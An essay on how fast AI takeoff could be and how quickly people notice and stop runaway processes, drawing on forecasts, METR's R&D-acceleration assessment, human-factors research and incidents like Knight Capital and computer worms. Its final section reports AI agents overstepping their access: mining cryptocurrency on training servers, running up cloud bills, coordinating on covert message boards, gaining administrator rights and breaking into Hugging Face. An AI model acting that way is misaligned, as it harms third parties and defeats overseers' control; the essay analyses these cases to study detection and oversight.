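AI researchers have argued for years about how fast "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, would be. In his 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 calculation that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky concluded that by the time people thought they ought to act, they would already have lost.

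The calculation concerns only the speed of thinking, though, and an AI that thinks very fast would still have to wait for materials such as steel to be delivered. In the same paper, Yudkowsky imagined an AI avoiding the wait for human factories by ordering custom-made DNA from laboratories and using the resulting proteins to build tiny machines that could build more machines. This scenario depends on a technology that nobody has demonstrated, and on the AI getting it to work with very little trial and error.

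In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom framed the question as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

How fast an AI system improves depends on optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of it, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next, so progress accelerates unless further improvements become harder at least as quickly. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. A fast takeoff would leave people almost no time to deliberate.

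The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky in a long exchange that began in 2008. He argued that progress comes from many small innovations, spread across many firms that copy and trade with one another, so a single project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the related argument that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it but still very useful. People would use that earlier system, and its effects would be visible throughout the economy.

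Gradual takeoff in this sense can still be quick. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Hanson has suggested that an economy of computer-simulated human minds might double about every month. A runaway process that grew at that rate would leave a window of less than seven months after detection at 1%, and a single process could grow much faster than the economy around it. A gradual takeoff supports the reply "someone would notice" mostly indirectly, because people would have seen weaker systems fail first and would have other capable systems to help them watch.

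Shermer sides with the gradualists. He quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He also cites the engineer Alan Winfield, who pointed out that the catastrophe requires a long series of ifs, ending with a failure to pull the plug. This is fair, but stopping the AI in time also requires a series of ifs, and counting them doesn't show which series is more likely to fail. Shermer also observes that no prediction of apocalypse has ever come true, but this is weaker evidence because nobody would have survived to record one that did. His better argument is that AI was developing slowly enough for people to build in checks at each stage. Whether that still holds depends on how fast AI is developing now.

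### How far AI is speeding up AI research

The closest outside look at that pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

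The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

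Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the public version, and METR writes that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it is hard to tell by how much.

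Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much more alarming conclusion from the public version. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She argues that models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so if algorithms alone are to double overall progress, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labour has to speed up about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

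Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The estimate adds only a little support because it came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. Simple output counts can mislead too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code, but calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain.

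If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 20% less time than the last. A hundredfold increase then takes about 15 months, compared with 27 if every doubling took four months. In this idealised model, any number of further doublings would fit into the next five months. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident, since its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

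Success on well-specified tasks may be a poor guide to the rest of research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's caveat that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on the more open-ended tasks, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

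Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the fullest case against a rapid takeoff. He compares forecasts with records of how AI performs on real work at Google and OpenAI. He finds that agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

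Naam acknowledges that a large gap does not necessarily give people much time, because even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. If task length doubled every four months, real work would catch up in a little over two years. He expects it to take longer because the gap has been widening: OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Still, OpenAI's update shows that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to run finished models, and people remained central to the research.

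These figures measure the abilities of models, so they are relevant to how long people have to prepare. They do not give a value of *d* for a runaway agent, because they do not measure the resources that any process holds. Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the capabilities index correspond to one doubling of task length. If that still held and the index rose twice as fast, task length would double in half the time, and 27 months of preparation would become 13.

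People may also notice the acceleration itself late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, so if the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the public learned of it nearly four months late.

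### Why people misjudge exponential growth

Even accurate measurements can lead to a bad decision if people misjudge how growth will continue. Suppose a process has grown from 0.5% to 1% of the catastrophic level in the past week. Someone who assumes it will keep growing by half a percentage point a week will expect it to take nearly four years to reach 100%, but if it is doubling weekly, it will take 46 days.

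In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing quantities, as lists of numbers or as graphs, and asked them to extend the series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below 10% of the correct value. The error was larger for faster growth, when people would have the least time to react to a runaway process. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers. Wagenaar and Han Timmers found in 1978 that giving people more data points did not help either, so checking an AI's resource use every minute may not lead to better forecasts than checking it every day.

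During the COVID-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) found that Americans tended to make the same error, perceiving the growth in cases as linear. Correcting this misperception increased their support for social distancing. This suggests that the bias affects which measures people will accept, so it could also delay a decision to shut down a runaway AI.

These experiments mostly tested unaided judgement. An engineer with a forecasting tool or a logarithmic chart, which shows steady doubling as a straight line, should do better. The wording of a warning also matters. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) gave people different descriptions of the same epidemic and asked them to judge the benefit of slowing it. Most participants badly underestimated the number of cases avoided. The bias shrank when growth was described by its doubling time, and it disappeared when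 people were asked how much time would be gained instead of how many cases would be avoided. An alert that reads "46 days left at the present rate" may therefore prompt a faster decision than one that reads "1% of capacity".

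## How quickly have people stopped ordinary automated processes that ran away?

Ordinary software has run away many times, and four well-documented cases show how long people needed to stop it. In all four, people noticed a problem within minutes or hours but took longer to find the cause, and by then most of the damage was usually done. Automatic limits can act much faster, but only against failures their designers foresaw. Detection has been slowest when an intruder was trying to stay hidden.

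### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software made share trades that nobody had asked for. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault was in a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of this program, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program. This left Power Peg with nothing to stop it once an order was complete, and Knight did not retest it. In July 2012, a technician installing an update missed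 one of the eight servers. The update reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so new orders that reached the missed server activated Power Peg.

Knight could have caught the error before it lost any money. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the program and the error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened 89 minutes after the first email, and the program began turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

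Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as trading began. However, the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's $2 million limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others, together more than 3,000 times the limit.

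The engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop sending orders and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

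Knight's staff could have disconnected the program from the market without knowing what was wrong with it. But that would also have cut off legitimate orders, which normally made up at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so it was a costly step to take on suspicion alone. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should do this. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could make similar errors.

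### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate the futures and stock markets. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its executive summary.

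At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although there were few real buyers left. It sold the 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale by the same company had taken more than five hours to reach that number.

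The first signal was the falling price, which triggered an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. At 2:45:28, the safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling slowed, buyers returned, and prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group, which runs the exchange, later testified that the contract rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

Nobody understood the crash at the time. Traders whose systems had shut down wondered whether their data were wrong or whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. The regulators published an incomplete explanation nearly five months later. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash, though how much he contributed is still disputed. The pause worked anyway, because it was triggered by a threshold and didn't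 depend on anyone knowing the cause.

The pause did not stop the selling program, which ran until about 2:51. It gave other traders time to come back, and could work only if enough of them did. Automatic pauses also helped to cause a separate crisis in individual shares. Many firms had set their own systems to stop trading after a sharp price move, and when these systems all stopped together, some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, but most kinds of damage can't be undone this way.

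### Two computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, gaining computing power and access rights as it spreads. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one of the earliest worms on the evening of 2 November 1988. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* reports that within hours it had infected hundreds or thousands of computers across the United States and made many of them unusable.

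People noticed the worm because it overloaded their computers. Morris had tried to limit its spread by having it check whether a computer already held a copy. To stop administrators from blocking the worm with a fake copy, he had it ignore the answer one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines could do little besides run them. Administrators found dozens or hundreds of unfamiliar processes, and when they killed some, others appeared. This is good evidence for the argument that resource acquisition has effects people notice. But a worm that took only a little from each machine might have run for much longer before anyone looked.

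Programmers at several universities captured the worm and analyzed it overnight. By early the next day they had found and published ways to contain it (Spafford 1989, *Crisis and aftermath*). The disruption still lasted many days, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*, partly because the fixes had to travel over the network that the worm was clogging. Some sites had disconnected themselves for safety and so could not receive the fixes. A friend of Morris's posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm in the early hours of 3 November, but they took more than a day to reach most readers.

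By 2003, a worm could spread faster than people could stop it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds in its early phase. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At that early rate, someone who spotted it at 1% of its final size would have had less than a minute to respond. Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, would have allowed about four hours.

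Slammer spread so fast because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet and did not wait for a reply before trying the next address. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) describes how it reached its full scanning rate in about three minutes, then slowed down, mainly because it had filled the available network capacity. It infected at least 75,000 machines. It carried no code meant to do damage, but the traffic alone knocked out cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

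Network operators recognised the attack from its traffic, and many sites were blocking the worm's packets within an hour, which is quick by human standards. This relieved the congestion, but the Moore team found that it did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. Blocking was also unusually practical because Slammer used a channel that few important services needed. If it had used the channel that carries web pages, the block might have done more harm than the worm. Microsoft had issued a patch months earlier, and organisations that had installed it were already protected from infection.

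### Human halts and automatic limits

Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop their own software, network operators took up to an hour to start filtering Slammer in large numbers, and the programmers who studied the Morris worm took a night. These times are respectable for people working out what was happening under pressure, but they were too long because the processes moved in seconds or minutes. If a process doubled every day and people noticed it at 1% of a catastrophic level, they would have nearly a week to stop it, which is ample time for any of these responses.

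For faster processes, Moore and colleagues concluded that defences have to be automatic. Stock exchanges have gone furthest in adopting such defences. After the Flash Crash, US regulators approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges also have pauses for the whole market, which they used several times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group, an industry group that reviewed those pauses, concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members included exchanges that operate the pauses, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without them.

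The evidence from other days is less favourable to trading pauses. On another turbulent day, 24 August 2015, exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that trade like shares) were much more expensive to trade than usual. SEC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices tended to be wider in funds that had more pauses. The pauses may have driven traders away, or the most disorderly funds may have triggered the most pauses.

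An automatic limit works only if its designers choose the right quantity and threshold. During the Flash Crash, prices did not fall far enough to trigger the market-wide pauses then in force. Knight had a rule against orders priced too far from the market, but most of its runaway orders were at ordinary prices, and the rule did not cover the 212 orders that triggered them. One of Knight's trading groups automatically shut down some strategies when losses passed a limit, but Knight had not linked any similar control to the program that failed. A check comparing the orders leaving that program with the orders entering it could have caught the problem almost immediately.

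### Intruders and stolen computing power

These four processes were easy to notice. People who break into computer networks usually try to stay hidden, and victims take much longer to find them. The security firm Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intrusions it investigated in 2024 had gone undetected for a median of 11 days, down from 416 days in 2011. In 11 days, a process that doubled its resources every week would roughly triple them, and one that doubled them every day would increase them about 2,000-fold.

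Mandiant belongs to Google and sells help with intrusions, so it benefits commercially when customers worry about slow detection. Its figures come from its own clients and leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Part of the improvement also comes from attackers announcing themselves, as gangs that lock a victim's files and demand a ransom must do. The median time to detection was five days when the attacker told the victim and 26 days when another outside party did. In 57% of cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation.

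Hidden cryptocurrency mining is closer to the runaway scenario because it steals computing power. Miners earn digital currency by having computers perform huge numbers of calculations. The electricity and hardware often cost more than the currency is worth, so it pays to use somebody else's. Google's *Threat Horizons* (2021) examined 50 recently compromised accounts on the company's cloud service and found mining in 86% of them. In 58% of cases, the attacker had downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in, which was too fast for a person to intervene.

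Stolen computing time eventually appears on the victim's bill. Microsoft's *Cryptojacking* (2023) describes attacks that cost victims more than $300,000 in computing fees. Some attackers first raised the victim's spending quotas, so a limit that the account holder can change gives little protection once a thief controls the account. Other attackers kept their usage low. In 2018, the security firm RedLock found cryptocurrency-mining software in Tesla's cloud account, where the intruders had limited processor use and disguised their network traffic. Tesla learned of the weakness from outsiders and said it fixed the problem within hours.

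Two cloud providers questioned Charles Parks about suspicious usage and unpaid balances, but his plausible explanations kept them from acting for months. US prosecutors said in 2024 that Parks had obtained $3.5 million of computing from the providers between January and August 2021 and used it to mine about $1 million of cryptocurrency. He registered numerous accounts under different names and persuaded the providers to raise his limits and defer his bills. Parks later pleaded guilty to fraud.

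Nobody knows how common hidden mining is. The published cases are only the ones somebody discovered, and most of the firms that count them sell protection against hidden mining.

### Why people miss or discount warnings

Experiments suggest that attentive people also make mistakes like Knight's failure to read its emails. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 82% of these faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but about a third when it was constant. People who only had to watch the gauges performed well, so the faults were not hard to see.

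Psychologists call this automation complacency, meaning that people check a machine less than they should because it has usually worked. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. They attribute it to how people divide their attention, which is often sensible, since an operator who constantly rechecked a reliable system would neglect other work. This weakens the reply that "someone would notice", because the better an automated system has behaved, the less closely people are likely to be watching when it fails.

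Too many warnings have a similar effect. Hospital staff become slower to respond to alarms or switch them off because most are false, a problem called alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% false.

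When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 automated jobs a day, and one runs away every 100 days. A monitor that catches 99% of runaway jobs and wrongly flags 0.5% of normal ones will raise about 50 false alarms a day, or about 5,000 for each real one. In experiments by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995), most people responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. If the company's operators did the same, they would probably not respond to the real alarm.

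People may also be worse at spotting a target when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) suspected that people were pressing the "no" key out of habit rather than failing to see the target, and most of the effect disappeared when they let volunteers correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when volunteers could make corrections. Reading server logs is a different task from searching pictures, so these exact rates don't apply to it.

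### How far the comparison applies to AI

None of the four processes could plan ways to avoid being stopped, so they were easier to stop than a capable AI agent might be. Morris had disguised his worm as an ordinary process, but it could not change its behaviour once administrators noticed it. Knight's program did not hide its trades, and Slammer's packets all looked alike, so one simple filter could block them. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a small change would have made Slammer harder to deal with. If it had stopped sending packets after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

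Human intruders and cryptocurrency miners are a better comparison in this respect, because they plan around the people watching. They show that a patient thief of computing power can last for days or months. But they are an imperfect guide too, since they mostly want a modest amount of money and have good reason to keep their thefts small. A process that kept growing would eventually lose the advantage of being small.

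In other ways, the old cases were harder to stop than a future one needs to be. Most of the people involved had no rehearsed response. Knight's engineers had no instructions for such an incident, and in 1988 few administrators had seen a worm. An organisation that has practised disconnecting its systems, and has told its staff they may do so if they suspect a problem, could probably stop a runaway process in much less than the 45 minutes Knight took. Companies that run AI agents also know that agents can misbehave, whereas Knight did not know that Power Peg still worked.

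The four cases are also famous because they went badly. Computers routinely shut down programs that use too much memory, and cloud accounts reach their spending caps, without anyone writing a report. These cases therefore cannot show what share of runaway processes people or automatic limits stop in time, and that share may be very high for ordinary software. They are more useful for showing where delays arise. At Knight, staff saw the positions at once and owned every server involved, yet spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the cause.

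## How have people responded when AI agents took resources or access they were not given?

AI agents have already used computing power, money and access rights in ways nobody intended. In the best-documented cases, an alarm, a bill or a person usually revealed this within days, but people tended to treat it as an ordinary technical fault. In the largest case, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet against the rules around 26 May 2026. The company did not start shutting down the test behind the Hugging Face break-in until 19 July, about eight weeks later.

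### Mining cryptocurrency on training servers

ROME is a language model that its developers trained to work as an agent. They trained it on servers at Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the model, describes how the cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from those servers early one morning. The traffic included patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems.

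The team first took the firewall alerts for a conventional security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic consistently appeared when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted processors from its own training to cryptocurrency mining and, in one case, had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address.

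The agent's tasks did not include this behaviour or require it. *Let It Flow* calls it an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, but there is little evidence for that reading. The developers do not report that the agent spent what it mined or used it to get more processors. A model trained on many examples of mining software might run some without any plan for the money.

The firewall, an ordinary security product, raised the alarm before the developers' own measures of training progress did. This supports the argument that resource acquisition leaves traces in places an AI's developers may not be watching. But the team could not tell from the trace what was happening, and worked it out only after several recurrences. The developers give no dates, so we don't know how long detection took, and they don't say how much computing power they lost.

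### A cloud bill of $6,531

In May 2026, an agent ran up a large bill while trying to index DN42, a hobby network whose members practise with the technology that connects the internet. According to the network engineer Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, the agent appeared on 9 May and asked an administrator to register it. It said its operator had given it a deadline of the following week and a key to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers.

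According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent had full access to the account and decided that the job needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, and supporting services. It then ran its setup instructions repeatedly, duplicating the whole setup each time. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894.

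The operator had given the agent permission to use the account, so this was waste and not theft. It is still the closest of these cases to a literal runaway process, because the agent's server use grew with each repetition and its access had no spending limit.

Other people noticed the agent well before the bill arrived. Members of DN42 discussed it in their chat channel on the first morning, and within two hours one of them worried that it would scan the network. But they had no control over the operator's account and little reason to protect the operator's money. Lan Tian describes "gaslighting" the agent and having fun with it. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours.

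According to InfoQ, AWS billing data can run up to 24 hours behind actual use, and AWS budget alerts rely on the same data, so an alert may arrive only after the money is spent. In another case, human thieves exploited the same delay when they used stolen keys to run up a $14,000 charge in a day at a small agency.

A separate AWS log records the creation of a server within minutes, so an alert based on that log could have reached the operator on the first day. A rule against large servers would have blocked the agent's request before it cost anything. Both controls already existed, but the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42 banned the agent and decided to admit only real people.

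### The first signs at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident is much better documented, because OpenAI published a timeline that dates many events to the minute. It began with agents misusing the server that supplied their software packages. On 20 April 2026, an agent wrote a file to the server, the first known case of an agent doing so. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, using the server as a message board.

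At this stage, the agents were using a shared password that OpenAI had given them for downloading software. They did not have to break into anything to leave messages, so a security system would have had no break-in to detect. But by 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. On the same day, agents using a different route wrote files to Hugging Face by using access keys that the site's users had left exposed online.

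Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The team noticed the internet access quickly, but by then the first note was two weeks old and the first file was 36 days old. OpenAI does not report that anyone stopped the runs at this point, but it acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

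### An alarm, an outage and a restart

A month later, staff had a much clearer warning. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

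OpenAI does not give their reasons. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so activity that would look like an intrusion elsewhere may have looked like part of the test. Stopping would probably have disrupted less than it would have at Knight Capital, where it meant cutting off customers' orders. Pausing an internal test would have delayed research without affecting customers.

The agents kept their access for eight more days. Late on 4 July, they used the server so heavily that it became unavailable. Like the Morris worm, they drew attention by overloading a machine that other people needed. Responders investigated the outage on 5 July and found unauthorised accounts and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline that day, removed the shared password from new research jobs, and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. OpenAI also reported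 the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The repair of the server was quick and competent, but it dealt with only part of the problem. The responders on 27 June had identified the message board more than a week before the restart. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed, or did not see why it mattered.

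Replacing the server also did not change the models. While agents could use the first message board, OpenAI had trained the research prototype that was behind most of the later activity. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. By that afternoon, they had used a different method to start a new message board.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

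*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the only independent investigation of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the main message board.

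OpenAI's researchers had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents used the board. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that were active on the board before and during the attack, over 90% joined it.

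On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's own systems, and that afternoon they began running commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to administrative access across several groups of machines. They had downloaded private source code by shortly before 1 a.m. on 13 July, about 44 hours after they first obtained confidential data.

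Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after the first breach, and had them locked out of a rented computing environment that they were using as a base. The response came too late to protect the source code. It was faster than Mandiant's 11-day median, but this is only one incident.

By then, most of the agents involved had stopped running. Around 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of those on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them. They do not know what it was or why it did so, so the biggest reduction in the attack may have been an accident.

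### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI could have halted the agents, but it did not know they were its own. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI reported unusual activity linked to the package server. The alert came from a separate evaluation, in which agents had regained administrator rights using access keys and other material that earlier agents had left on the server. It had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

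In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's groups of machines. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved the challenge it had been set. Five and a half hours is quick for ordinary incident response, but agents can do a lot in that time.

OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so it might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI without the alert.

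Some use of the models involved continued after the test was stopped. OpenAI reports that it had shut down the workloads using that family of research models by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

### Where the time went

The table shows how long people took to get a first signal and how long they then took to act on it. The dates and times come from OpenAI, InfoQ and Lan Tian. ROME is missing because its developers published no dates.

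| Unwanted activity | Began | Time to first known signal | Time from signal to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated servers on AWS | 9 May | About 1 day | Short; exact time unknown |
| First message board at OpenAI | 12 May | 14 days | 40 days |
| Administrator access to OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 1 day | 8 days |
| Renewed internet access at OpenAI | 8 July | 11 days | 5.6 hours |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, as handled by Hugging Face | 11 July | Unknown | About 2 days from the start |

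In May and June, most of OpenAI's delay came after staff had seen a signal. In July, most of it came before the first internal alert, and OpenAI acted within hours of that alert. The outage two weeks earlier may have served as a small warning shot, making responders more willing to halt the runs. But the July alert concerned more serious behaviour than the June one, so the quicker decision doesn't prove that responders had learned from the first incident.

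OpenAI's detection lag depends on which event is counted as the start of the unwanted behaviour. The company took nine days after the Hugging Face breach on 11 July to understand that its agents were involved. The lag is 69 days if counted from the first note on 12 May, and 91 days if counted from the first file on 20 April. Nine days is the fairest figure for the break-in itself, but the longer figures better measure how long the company missed a developing problem.

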